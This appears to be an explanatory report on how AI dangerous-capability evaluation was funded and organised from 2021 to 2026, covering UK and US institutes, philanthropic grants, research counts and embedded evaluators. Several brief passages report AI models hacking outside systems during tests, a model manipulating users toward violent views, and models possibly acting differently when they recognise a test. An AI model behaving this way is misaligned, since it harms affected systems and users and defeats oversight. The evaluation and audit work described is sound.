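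The plan extended AISI's funding to the end of the decade, as the government had promised in 2023. It is harder to judge whether the amount was as much as promised, because DSIT had tied the promised amount to the taskforce's 2024–25 funding without giving a figure.

For comparison, DSIT gave the UK Space Agency £668 million in 2025–26, about ten times as much as it gave AISI. But AISI says it also has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, which its budget doesn't include. An independent evaluator would have to rent or borrow that computing power. Companies also let AISI test models that are not yet for sale.

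The government increased AISI's budget again in October 2026. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for testing and research, which the Chancellor, John Healey, included in his Budget on 28 October. The Treasury did not say over what period the money would be spent, so the effect on AISI's yearly budget is unclear. If AISI spends it all by March 2030, it will have one and a half times what DSIT had planned for the four years to that date.

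The increase came after a few months of AI security incidents. Some involved OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing, and in September it emerged that an OpenAI model had hacked an Australian government website for health statistics. Two days before the UK announcement, governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, an AFP report, presents these events as background to the UK package. They very likely made the money easier to justify, though a budget of this size would normally take months to prepare.

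As part of the package, the government also promised £165 million for AI and biosecurity, of which £100 million was for a new laboratory. The £100 million is not evaluation funding, because the laboratory will use AI to detect biological threats, not test whether AI could help create them.

### A smaller American institute

The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, during the UK's summit. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards and measurement agency. In its spending law for the 2024 financial year, Congress allowed NIST to spend up to $10 million setting up the institute. That was much less than the UK's £100 million, though the two sums are not directly comparable because the UK's covered more than evaluation and was not a yearly budget.

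The institute drew on some of the same people. In April 2024 the Commerce Department named Christiano its head of AI safety. That month the two governments also agreed to collaborate on testing, standards and research. NIST set up a consortium of outside organizations to advise on AI safety as well. METR is a member, but membership doesn't by itself come with government payment.

In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements that gave the American institute access to major new models before and after release. The agreements didn't provide a budget. The institute and its British counterpart tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 under these agreements later that year.

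The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, dropping "safety" from the name. The center kept the job of evaluating AI capabilities that might threaten national security, including those relevant to cyberattacks and to biological and chemical weapons.

### What did governments ask companies to do?

The UK's first request was for access to companies' models. In June 2023, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI voluntarily promised to give the taskforce that access, and the government would pay its own researchers to do the testing. But when a government asks companies to test their own models, it creates work for their staff, and perhaps for outside evaluators, without spending anything itself.

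The White House took the second approach in July 2023, when seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) promised to have their most powerful new models tested before release by their own staff and by independent experts. The tests would include biological, chemical and cyber risks, and whether a model could copy itself. These were dangerous capabilities, though the commitments didn't use that term, and the list looked a lot like what OpenAI and ARC Evals had already tested in GPT-4.

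The White House offered no money for the testing. Companies would pay for their own tests, and they didn't have to pay the outside experts or choose any particular group. The request did lead indirectly to some grants through the AI Safety Fund.

President Joe Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 went further, because it was not voluntary. It required developers of certain very powerful models to give the government the results of their red-team tests. The order defined these models partly by what they might be able to do:

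- make it substantially easier for non-experts to design or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enable powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically;
- evade human control through deception.

Until the Commerce Department chose a better criterion, the reporting rule would apply to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. This threshold was easier to check than the definition, because a developer knows how much computing it has used but may not know what its model can do until someone tests it.

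Biden could order NIST to write testing guidelines and the Energy Department to develop evaluations for nuclear, biological and chemical threats, but only Congress could give them money for the work. Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025, which ended its reporting requirement. The American institute survived because Congress had funded it separately.

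According to AISI, companies at the November 2023 Bletchley Park summit agreed that governments should test their models before release. This agreement was also voluntary. The companies' earlier promise of access did not automatically extend to AISI, and DSIT wrote that it would have to seek the same access for the new institute. AISI therefore had a secure budget before it had any legal right to access the models it was supposed to test.

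The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them and try to provoke harmful behaviour, to find and reduce that risk. These duties began to apply in August 2025. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of Biden's threshold. Developers pay for the testing, and can do much of it themselves or hire others.

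In September 2025 California adopted a lighter version, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and disclose how much they involved outside evaluators. Disclosure makes it more embarrassing to go without an outside evaluator, but the law doesn't require developers to hire one, so it doesn't guarantee evaluators any business.

The EU's AI Office, which oversees the rules for general-purpose models, can evaluate models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It has a small contract with METR, which METR describes as technical assistance, so the EU may be paying for advice on evaluations rather than for the evaluations themselves.

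## In what order did the work, the money and the named categories arrive?

Testing came first, then grants to the groups doing it, then public offers to fund more testing. This order holds if "evaluation" means testing for severe harm and "funding" means money given for that purpose. Under looser definitions, Open Philanthropy was involved almost from the beginning. It offered money for measuring AI risks in October 2021 and gave ARC general support in March 2022, around the time ARC Evals began.

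| Date | Event | Kind of date | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | OpenAI publishes its Codex tests | Work | Month of publication; the tests were earlier |
| 28 October 2021 | Open Philanthropy's alignment call includes measuring risks | Named category (broad) | Day of a forum copy |
| 2022 | ARC sets up ARC Evals | Work | Year |
| March 2022 | Open Philanthropy gives ARC $265,000 | Money (general support) | Month of award |
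| August 2022 | OpenAI starts recruiting specialists to test GPT-4 | Work | Month |
| November 2022 | Open Philanthropy gives ARC $1.25 million | Money (general support) | Month of award |
| 17 March 2023 | ARC describes its tests of GPT-4 and Claude | Work | Day of publication; the tests were earlier |
| 24 April 2023 | UK commits £100 million to its taskforce | Money (government, purpose later changed) | Day of announcement |
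| By 30 April 2023 | SFF recommends $3,247,000 for ARC's Evals Team | Money (for evaluation) | Latest possible day |
| 29 May 2023 | Apollo Research launches | Work (new organization) | Day |
| June 2023 | Open Philanthropy gives Apollo $1,535,480 | Money (for evaluation) | Month of award |
| 12 June 2023 | UK announces that AI companies will give it access to models | Government request | Day of announcement |
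| July 2023 | White House announces companies' promises on testing | Government request | Month |
| 7 September 2023 | UK taskforce's first report makes evaluation its mission | Named category (government) | Day |
| By 20 October 2023 | UK taskforce signs contracts with outside companies | Money (government) | Latest possible day |
| 25 October 2023 | AI companies and philanthropists announce the AI Safety Fund | Named category | Day |
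| 30 October 2023 | Biden orders developers to report test results | Government request | Day |
| 10 November 2023 | Open Philanthropy publishes its call for agent benchmarks | Named category | Day |
| April 2024 | AI Safety Fund makes its first grants | Money (under a named category) | Month |
| 5 November 2024 | AISI offers bounties for dangerous-capability evaluations | Named category (government) | Day |

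The day for the 2021 call comes from abergal's *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP* (2021), a copy on the forum LessWrong. The foundation may have posted its own page slightly earlier, but a few days would not change the call's place in the table. The missing month for ARC Evals matters much more, because two of the grants to ARC date from the same year.

### Counting the days

Apollo Research is the easiest case to measure because it announced its launch on an exact day, 29 May 2023. The UK taskforce published its first report 101 days later, on 7 September. Cotra published Open Philanthropy's call for agent benchmarks on 10 November, 165 days after Apollo's launch.

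Apollo launched with some starter funding. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* gives the award date only as June 2023, so the grant came between 3 and 32 days after the launch. The public call came after the grant.

ARC Evals waited longer for a funding category. ARC described its tests of GPT-4 and Claude on 17 March 2023, 222 days before the AI Safety Fund and 238 days before Open Philanthropy's call. The team's own first named grant came much sooner, at most 44 days after ARC's post, dating both by when they became public. But SFF may have chosen to fund the team before the post appeared.

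The AI Safety Fund came 16 days before Open Philanthropy's call. Both go back to that summer, so the gap is too short to show who decided first.

The AI Safety Fund made its first grants between 159 and 188 days after its launch. The UK took up to 179 days to go from announcing £100 million to signing contracts with outside companies. Dating these two sources by their announcements therefore places them about half a year before researchers could spend the money.

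### Changing the definitions

ARC Evals could have started on any day in 2022, so its lead or lag against each funding date is a range:

| Start of the work | Start of the funding | Which came first |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Codex tests, July 2021 | Open Philanthropy's offer to fund risk measurement, October 2021 | Work, by 3 to 4 months |
| ARC Evals, 2022 | Open Philanthropy's offer to fund risk measurement, October 2021 | Funding, by 2 to 14 months |
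| ARC Evals, 2022 | General support for ARC, March 2022 | Unknown |
| ARC Evals, 2022 | SFF's grant to the Evals Team, public by 30 April 2023 | Work, by 4 to 16 months |
| ARC Evals, 2022 | AI Safety Fund, 25 October 2023 | Work, by 10 to 22 months |

The 2021 call is the only evidence here of a funding category that came before independent evaluation. It counts because it invited work on dangerous skills such as hacking, but it did so in only a few sentences, which a researcher looking for evaluation money could easily have missed.

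The first named category mainly about dangerous capabilities or agents arrived 10 to 22 months after ARC Evals began. The gap was probably more than a year, because the team needed time to hire people and prepare before it tested GPT-4 and Claude.

If general support is included, philanthropic funding came much closer to the start of the work, because Open Philanthropy and Tallinn were already supporting ARC in 2022. Whether they count as early funders of evaluation depends on whether a funder has to know what it is funding.

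Some of the money counts as arriving later if capability evaluations are strictly separated from alignment evaluations. Open Philanthropy first mentioned capability evaluations in its description of its second grant to Apollo, which Good Ventures' *Apollo Research — General Support* dates to May 2024. By this standard, its funding for capability evaluations at Apollo began 11 months later than if both kinds are counted. The date of SFF's funding for ARC's Evals Team stays the same, because that team was already testing capabilities.

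Whether government funding came early or late depends on what counts as a funding category. The UK taskforce said in September 2023 that it was building a team to evaluate advanced AI, 48 days before the AI Safety Fund. If a government's budget for its own testers counts, the UK named evaluation before philanthropists devoted a fund to it. But outsiders couldn't apply for that budget. If a category has to be open to them, the UK's clearest one is AISI's bounty programme, which came 377 days after the AI Safety Fund.

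#### How one database lost the early money

*A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a LessWrong post with a database of 323 events, shows how much these choices matter. It finds no itemized grants for evaluations before 2024, followed by about $96.7 million, nearly all of it in 2024 and 2025. Those figures make it look as if the field worked unpaid for two years and then received a lot of money.

The author lists seven sources that make up the $96.7 million. About $76 million is government money from Canada ($36.5 million), the US institute at NIST ($10 million), Australia ($19.7 million) and the EU AI Office ($9.8 million). Some of these figures are multi-year budgets, and an institute's budget pays for more than evaluations. Another $19.2 million comes from the AI Safety Fund and Schmidt Sciences.

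The remaining $1.5 million is from Open Philanthropy. The amount matches Apollo's startup grant of June 2023, and if it is the same grant, some of the evaluation money arrived before 2024. The list does not include SFF's $3.2 million to ARC's Evals Team, which came even earlier.

The largest difference comes from the UK taskforce's £100 million, which the author put under "field-building", a category for funds, fellowships and other infrastructure. That is $125 million at the database's exchange rate, more than all the funding the author classed as evaluation. Moving it to evaluation would make 2023 the largest year for evaluation funding instead of a year with none. Neither category fits exactly, because only an unknown share of the £100 million went to evaluation.

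### Did testing grow before the funding calls?

The table of dates covers only a few groups and funders, so larger counts of AI safety research are a useful check. Most of these counts were already rising quickly in 2023, and several rose even faster in 2024. The calls would look more important if research had been flat until late 2023 and then grown quickly.

#### Datasets and benchmarks

*SafetyPrompts*, by Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, reviews 144 open datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models. Researchers published 9 of them by the end of 2020, 16 in 2021, 17 in 2022, 43 in 2023 and 59 in 2024. The team links the surge to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

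The AI Safety Fund and Open Philanthropy's call appeared in the last ten weeks of 2023. Datasets take time to build, so grants under either one could have paid for very few, if any, of that year's 43 datasets. Earlier grants may have paid for some.

These datasets are only a rough proxy for dangerous-capability evaluations. Thirty-three of them test for social bias, and the team left out datasets for general capabilities and for models that write code, which excludes many tests of hacking. The team also found about a third of the datasets by following references in papers about the others. This method tends to miss recent work, so the slowdown in 2024 may be smaller than it looks.

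The share of datasets from 2023 also depends on the date of the count. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) cites about 46%, from an earlier edition of the review. The share is 30% in the later edition, partly because even more datasets had come out in 2024 by then.

*AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 safety benchmarks and shows the same jump, followed by a decline. The yearly count rose 307% to a peak of 57 in 2023, which implies about 14 in 2022. It fell 18% in 2024 and more steeply in 2025. Solanke links the peak to GPT-4 and interprets the decline as a shift from making new benchmarks to improving existing ones.

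The decline may also come from gaps in the catalogue, since recent benchmarks are harder to find and have had less time to become known. Röttger's team found more datasets in 2024 than in 2023, and other counts of safety research kept rising through 2025. Both catalogues show the jump in 2023, which is more useful than the decline for dating the growth.

The number of agent tests grew later. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, found only 2 agent-safety benchmarks from 2023 but 40 in total by early 2026, with the fastest growth in 2025. These benchmarks are closer to ARC Evals' work because they test what a model does when it can use tools. On one of them, AgentHarm, GPT-4o completed 48–55% of harmful tasks even without any attempt to get around its safeguards.

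Li and colleagues excluded benchmarks that measure only how well an agent performs, which rules out much of what Open Philanthropy asked for in 2023. Having more benchmarks did not bring agreement about which agents were safest. The team tested twelve models on four benchmarks and compared the rankings using Kendall's W, which was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Some disagreement was likely, since the benchmarks covered three kinds of risk.

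#### Papers

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, another LessWrong post, covers the 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) accepted between 2019 and 2026. A language model read each title and abstract and classified 2,328 of the papers as AI safety, including 48 from 2022, 101 from 2023 and 370 from 2024. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* uses a keyword search to count preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. That count also doubled in 2023 and grew faster in 2024.

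| Count | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Fastest growth since 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety datasets (Röttger and colleagues) | 16 | 17 | 43 | 59 | not covered | 2023 |
| Safety benchmarks (Solanke) | – | about 14 | 57 | about 47 | lower | 2023 |
| Conference papers (*How much of ML research is about AI safety?*) | 31 | 48 | 101 | 370 | 744 | 2024 |
| Preprints (*A Genealogy of AI Safety*) | 351 | 427 | 890 | 2,191 | 3,813 | 2024 |

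Delays may explain part of the difference between the first two rows and the last two. Conferences accept papers months after researchers write them, so some of the work in the 2024 total dates from 2023. Preprints appear sooner, but a follow-up paper using a new dataset still takes time.

A much broader count by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) also shows the jump in 2023. ETO, which tracks research on new technologies, estimated that about 45,000 articles related to AI safety came out between 2018 and 2023. Its *Still a drop in the bucket* reports that the yearly number grew by 312% over that period.

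How much safety research has grown depends heavily on what counts as safety. *Brainrot* (2026) found about 600 safety papers at top AI conferences in 2022 and more than 2,000 in 2025, a little over a threefold increase. Over the same years, the count in *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* rose more than fifteenfold, from 48 to 744. *Brainrot* also includes conferences on language processing, but its wider definition of safety probably explains much of the difference.

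Only 55 of the 2,328 safety papers at the big conferences, about 2%, are on dangerous-capability evaluation, and there were almost none in the early years. Much of this work doesn't appear at conferences because evaluators often publish reports and blog posts instead. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists 34 papers on capability evaluations, 13 on autonomy and 6 on biological and chemical weapons. Its capability category also includes tests of a model's tendencies, so not all 34 would fit a strict definition.

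The broader subject of safety papers changed too. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that more than half were about understanding models in 2020, but by 2025 most were about attacking or constraining them. Work on robustness, defences, control of capabilities and threat modelling grew from 18% to 60% of the total. The early percentages are unreliable because there were so few papers, and in the other conference count, resistance to attacks was already the largest area from 2020 to 2022.

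#### Staff and funders

Staff numbers are too rough to show whether hiring sped up before or after late 2023. The estimated full-time staff at technical AI safety organizations rose from about 300 in 2022 to about 600 in 2025, when METR, Apollo and AISI had about 100 between them. But these estimates miss many people in universities and companies, and the two totals are three years apart. AISI's growth is easier to date because the UK government hired nearly all of the institute's researchers after June 2023.

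The conference papers also give some idea of who funded the wider growth. Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgments of 120 safety papers, and the next philanthropic funder in 10. But only about 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers with available text had a confirmed link to any of the safety organizations or funders on the project's list. The share with such a link fell from 5 of 9 papers in 2019 to 150 of 954 in 2026, so most of the growth came from researchers outside this group.

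The project estimates that it missed about 10% of affiliations, and it may have missed some acknowledgments too. These figures also cover all safety research, and the 55 papers on dangerous-capability evaluations could have depended on specialist funders much more than the rest.

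## Did policy demand pull the research ahead of grantmaking?

Policy demand did not prompt the first independent evaluations, because ARC Evals had tested GPT-4 and Claude before the UK funded its taskforce or the White House asked companies to commit to testing. The founders of ARC Evals and Apollo Research expected companies and governments to need such tests, and they worked to create that demand. Government requests had more effect on later funding, including the AI Safety Fund in 2023 and some grants in 2026.

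Four explanations fit at least part of this history:

- **Governments asked and researchers responded.** The requests should then be older than the teams, and the teams should have mentioned them when they started.
- **Founders expected the demand and built for it.** The work should come before the requests, and the founders should have written about future rules and tried to influence them.
- **Funders created the field.** Grants for evaluation should be older than the teams, or the founders should have changed their plans to get the money.
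- **Rapid AI progress moved everyone at once.** Companies, evaluators, foundations and governments should all have acted soon after the same advances and given them as a reason.

More than one of these can be true. People also tend to give reasons they think donors or officials will like, so their statements are more convincing when the dates support them.

### What the founders expected

Beth Barnes told Filan in 2024 that she, Paul Christiano and their colleague Hjalmar Wijk started thinking in about late 2022 about what AI companies should promise. They first considered asking each company to write a safety case, a reasoned argument that its model was safe enough, and having someone else review it. Then they tried to write a common standard that would require specific precautions after specific test results.

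The standard was hard to write because the companies were so different. Google, for example, already had a team and isolated machines for protecting Gmail data, so it could meet some security requirements much more easily than OpenAI could. A rule that covered every case needed a long list of exceptions, and a simple rule was far stricter than necessary. The team writing the standard eventually encouraged each company to set its own red lines, and hoped that outside pressure would improve them over time.

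Any of these schemes would need evaluations, because a company can't keep a promise to stop at a dangerous capability unless someone can tell when a model has it. ARC Evals was therefore developing the tests together with the promises that would depend on them. Barnes said that threat models and evaluations mostly influenced policy, rather than the reverse. The policy work influenced them mainly by showing which precautions companies would find most burdensome.

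Barnes was looking back after several companies had adopted such policies, which may have made the plan seem clearer than it was. But the Future of Life Institute published a description of its grant to the team in July 2023 that supports her account. The institute wanted metrics that companies could base commitments on and did not mention a request from any government. The grant recommendation had been public since April, three months before the White House announced its commitments.

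Apollo Research was more explicit about working with government when it launched in May 2023. It planned to audit the leading AI companies externally and to help policymakers draft rules on auditing. Two weeks later, the UK announced that companies would give its taskforce access to their models. The prospect of that access could have shaped Apollo's launch plans only if its founders had already heard about the talks.

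Apollo also wanted to increase the demand for its work. It planned to demonstrate dangerous capabilities in controlled settings, partly so that lawmakers would understand why people were worried. It argued that safety researchers at the time had to show that a model was dangerous, and it wanted companies to have to prove their models safe instead, as drug makers and aircraft manufacturers do. If lawmakers had already been asking for audits, Apollo would have had less need to persuade them.

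This supports the view that founders expected the demand and built for it, but their expectations explain the form of the work better than the decision to start it. Barnes described METR's mission as ensuring that dangerous AI did not take the world by surprise, and only about 10% of its staffing went to policy, mostly one person. Apollo devoted half its programme to interpretability, which was far from ready for use in audits. Both groups seem to have started because they were afraid of what AI might do, and rules were a way to make companies act on the results.

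The founders' expectations also cannot explain OpenAI's tests of Codex in 2021, because OpenAI was examining its own product and no independent evaluator existed yet.

### Were governments already asking?

In August 2021, a month after OpenAI published those tests, Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, were still trying to persuade governments to measure AI at all. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* argued that traditional ways of governing technology were too slow for AI. It recommended that governments invest in staff and infrastructure to track what AI systems could do and how they affected society, so that officials would have earlier warning of dangerous new capabilities and of harmful systems already in use.

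Their proposal covered much more than dangerous-capability evaluation, and they were arguing for government demand, so it is not itself an example of that demand. It is good evidence that people outside government had worked out the idea nearly two years before the UK taskforce adopted something like it. One of them helped run a company that later had to undergo the tests.

In 2023, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, asked for comments on how to hold AI developers accountable. ARC Evals sent its response on 11 June, according to METR's list of updates. By then the team had tested GPT-4 and received its first named grant, so the request came too late to have prompted its work. METR has answered at least four more US government consultations since then.

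Government requests are a more convincing explanation for the AI Safety Fund. OpenAI and its partners announced it three months after the White House commitments and called it "an important part of fulfilling" their promise to help outsiders report weaknesses.

The same companies had another reason to create the fund. They wrote that AI capabilities had advanced quickly over the previous year and that academic safety research needed to keep up. They also had an interest in showing that they were keeping their White House promise, and the fund was a fairly cheap way to do so. The promise did not oblige them to pay for new tests of dangerous capabilities, but it probably influenced when they created the fund and how they presented it. It is a weaker explanation for Jaan Tallinn's contribution, because he had been supporting ARC since 2022.

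Open Philanthropy cited rapid progress and expert disagreement, not government requests, as reasons for its call for agent benchmarks that November. It hoped harder tests would produce a scientific consensus that governments could then use to set requirements in proportion to the risk.

The policy debate may still have affected the decision. Cotra wrote her description of the projects in late July and early August 2023, just after the White House announcement, and the published call refers to Senate testimony by AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. But Open Philanthropy used the testimony as evidence of what experts believed and didn't claim that the Senate had asked for benchmarks.

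### How evaluators influenced governments

In 2023, evaluators influenced governments at least as much as governments influenced them. When the Frontier AI Taskforce announced its first partners, Ian Hogarth wrote that leading on AI safety did not mean "starting from scratch". He introduced ARC Evals by citing its earlier tests of whether models could replicate and adapt on their own.

Christiano and Bengio were two of the seven initial members of the taskforce's advisory board. But three of the other five came from the national security side of government, including the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ. They had their own reasons to worry about cyberattacks and weapons, and the board's membership doesn't show whose advice the taskforce followed.

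The May 2023 definition by Shevlane and colleagues shows the overlap between researchers, companies and officials more clearly. At least three of its co-authors were working with the UK government within four months: Christiano, Bengio, and Divya Siddarth of the Collective Intelligence Project, who joined the taskforce on secondment. Whittlestone and Clark, who had earlier proposed that governments monitor AI in general, were also co-authors, and the new paper described a much more specific set of things to test.

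Some government documents from later that year overlap with the team's list of nine dangerous capabilities. The UK government gave its institute tasks covering at least four of the nine: cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, deception and self-proliferation. The three abilities that Biden's executive order used to define a dangerous model also matched items on the list. Open Philanthropy cited the same paper when it argued in its call that existing benchmarks were inadequate.

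The resemblance doesn't prove that officials took their ideas from Shevlane and colleagues. OpenAI had been testing for several of the same dangers since 2022, and governments were talking to OpenAI directly. Intelligence agencies already knew that cyberattacks and biological weapons were dangerous. Self-replication is better evidence of the evaluators' influence, because it was an unusual thing for a government to test and ARC Evals had made it the centre of its work.

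Responsible scaling policies, in which companies promise precautions if their models pass certain tests, developed in a similar way. Barnes told Filan that most of the idea came from her team, although Anthropic had developed some of it independently. Anthropic published the first policy in September 2023. The UK government then encouraged companies to adopt such policies at the Bletchley Park summit, and several more companies agreed to write them at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The idea went from a discussion within a small nonprofit to something governments asked of companies in roughly 18 months.

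METR also paid outsiders to write tests before the government did. It announced a bounty for difficult agent tasks in December 2023, almost eleven months before AISI launched its own programme with METR's help. So even where a government said it would pay for evaluations, an evaluator had sometimes tried the method first.

This evidence suggests that researchers weren't simply responding to government requests. It doesn't show that governments would have ignored evaluation without ARC Evals or Apollo, since officials had other advisers and were watching the same AI progress. The evaluators probably influenced what governments tested more than whether they tested at all.

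### Did philanthropists help create the demand?

Policy demand is hard to separate from philanthropic money because philanthropists had been paying for AI policy work for years. If their grantees persuaded governments to ask for evaluations, the funders were partly responsible for that demand. Comparing the date of a government request with the date of an evaluation grant would then miss the funders' earlier contribution.

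The largest well-known example is the $55 million Open Philanthropy granted Georgetown University in 2019 to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which advises policymakers on AI and national security. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, moved to the White House in 2021 and became head of RAND in 2022. RAND became one of the UK taskforce's partners in 2023. Open Philanthropy could not have planned all of this, but its grant helped build a group of people who understood both AI and government.

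The Georgetown center studied subjects such as computer chips, skilled workers and competition with China. Open Philanthropy funded it to improve AI policy in general, and a government official who had read its research would not necessarily have concluded that models needed tests for self-replication. Four years passed between the grant and the first £100 million for the UK taskforce. Policy funding by itself doesn't explain why governments acted in 2023 rather than in 2020 or 2021, though it may explain why they had advisers ready by then.

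In a more direct example, a philanthropic fund openly paid to preserve a government's demand for evaluations. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes a $100,000 grant to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK think tank, for opinion polls and a media operation to defend Britain's AI safety institutions. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, thought that political support for AISI had weakened and that rebuilding it would cost much more than protecting it now.

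That grant shows that funders see policy work and evaluation as connected, though it can't show what happened before 2023. Founders Pledge argued that building evaluation capacity was "worthless" if the institutions that used it disappeared. A funder who believed this in 2019 would have had good reason to support policy groups first.

Philanthropy may have created some of the demand, but that doesn't show it created the field. METR says that independent funding has been crucial to its choice of research. Yet ARC Evals had tested GPT-4 before it received a grant of its own, and Apollo had its plans and staff before Open Philanthropy gave it a startup grant. Funders made the work possible and helped it grow, but the researchers seem to have supplied most of the ideas.

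### Rapid progress as a shared cause

AI progress best explains why so much happened in 2023. Apollo's launch, the first grants for evaluation, the White House commitments and the main funding calls all came within eight months of GPT-4's release that March. The AI Safety Fund's backers and Open Philanthropy both gave rapid progress as a reason, though they were addressing different audiences.

ARC Evals started in 2022, before this burst of activity, and ChatGPT did not appear until the end of November that year. This timing is a smaller problem for the explanation than it seems, because Barnes and Christiano had both worked at OpenAI and could see progress that most officials and donors could not, so they would naturally have reacted earlier.

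Progress in AI created urgency, but it can't by itself explain why people chose evaluation. Someone worried about GPT-4 might have called for a ban, built better defences against cyberattacks, or focused entirely on interpretability. Evaluation had an advantage because ARC Evals had already done some, and founders and policy researchers had explained how governments and companies could use the results.

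### A second test in 2026

By 2026, governments and companies had promised more outside testing than anyone could yet carry out. The year is therefore a useful second test of whether demand attracts researchers and money. If it does, groups should have grown or changed their work after these promises, and their funders should have mentioned the promises.

The European Union set the firmest deadline. Its AI Office gained the power to enforce rules on the most advanced models on 2 August 2026, two years after the law took effect. Founders Pledge concluded that regulators had the authority to test these models but "not yet the means" to do so properly. Founders Pledge also pointed to Trump's June executive order directing the US government to test models for cyber capabilities before release. Developers would give agencies up to 30 days of early access.

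Founders Pledge made three grants to fill this gap, worth $763,000 together:

- FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, received $500,000 to develop tests of manipulation for a group of organizations working with the EU AI Office.
- Apart Research received $200,000 for a six-month task force that was running manipulation tests for the same office before the August deadline.
- The EvalEval Coalition received $63,000 for a public dashboard that lets people compare evaluation results across models and companies.

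The grants to FAR.AI and Apart are the clearest cases here of philanthropic money following policy demand. The EU had created a duty, the regulator lacked the capacity to carry it out, and a fund paid nonprofits to help. Founders Pledge gave this as its reason at the time. The law may also have affected which danger the nonprofits tested for, since the EU AI Office was responsible for safety standards on manipulation, while Google was the only major developer that tracked manipulation as a formal capability in its published safety framework.

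But FAR.AI had worked on manipulation before it got the grant. It had found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence while refusing a direct request to do so. Google then built its own tests and reduced how often Gemini complied on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. FAR.AI already had a test when the regulator needed one, much as ARC Evals had in 2023.

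#### The promise to let evaluators inside

Companies promised to work with independent evaluators in September 2026, after their models broke into outside systems during tests that summer. Amodei pledged to bring independent evaluators inside Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly followed. At the end of the month, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that included working with an outside auditor or evaluator.

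An "embedded" evaluator works inside a company for weeks or months and can examine how it trains, tests and uses its models. Earlier outside evaluators often tested a finished model shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says this was no longer enough, because a model might do serious damage while a company was using it internally and might behave differently if it recognized a test. Apollo added that testing only the final model could not have caught the breach of the AI developer platform Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

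Evaluators had wanted better access long before the companies offered it. Apollo had expected since its launch that it would eventually need to look inside models. METR had called its early work with Anthropic and OpenAI an informal pilot, and had argued that third-party evaluators should have formal arrangements and commitments on access. The companies' 2026 promises met existing requests from evaluators and also created new work for them.

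The new arrangements came within about two months. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The company was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements for Apollo, METR, Transluce (which studies AI behaviour) and Goodfire (which studies what happens inside models).

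These were small teams on short assignments. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that would spend four months inside OpenAI checking whether models tried to undermine their developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot that would cover OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR would examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far. Much of this is alignment evaluation, so a strict count of dangerous-capability evaluations would exclude it.

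OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* connected its programme to the White House agreement. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as writing that the assessments "also support" its commitments under that agreement. As with the AI Safety Fund three years earlier, a company named a promise to the government as one reason for its attention to outside testing. The agreement had no legal force, and the summer's incidents had given OpenAI plenty of other reasons.

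#### Which evaluators were already growing?

METR's biggest increase in funding came before the September promises, so the promises can't have caused it. On 14 August, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that it received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because donors may pay commitments over several years.

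The donors may have responded to demand that already existed. METR had reviewed risk reports for Anthropic since 2025, and in March 2026 one of its employees spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring. Donors had also seen models become much better at hacking that spring. METR intended to spend the money on work that included studies of autonomous capabilities, risk assessments and incident investigations, so the money would have been useful with or without embedded evaluators.

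Other groups were growing or trying new methods at the same time. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests models on tasks from particular industries, grew from eight employees to about 30 during 2026 and announced $40 million in funding in August. Its growth is weak evidence of demand for dangerous-capability evaluation, since businesses may just want to know which model does their work best. Apollo wrote on 29 September that it had started taking steps towards becoming an embedded evaluator a couple of months earlier, which may have been before Amodei's pledge.

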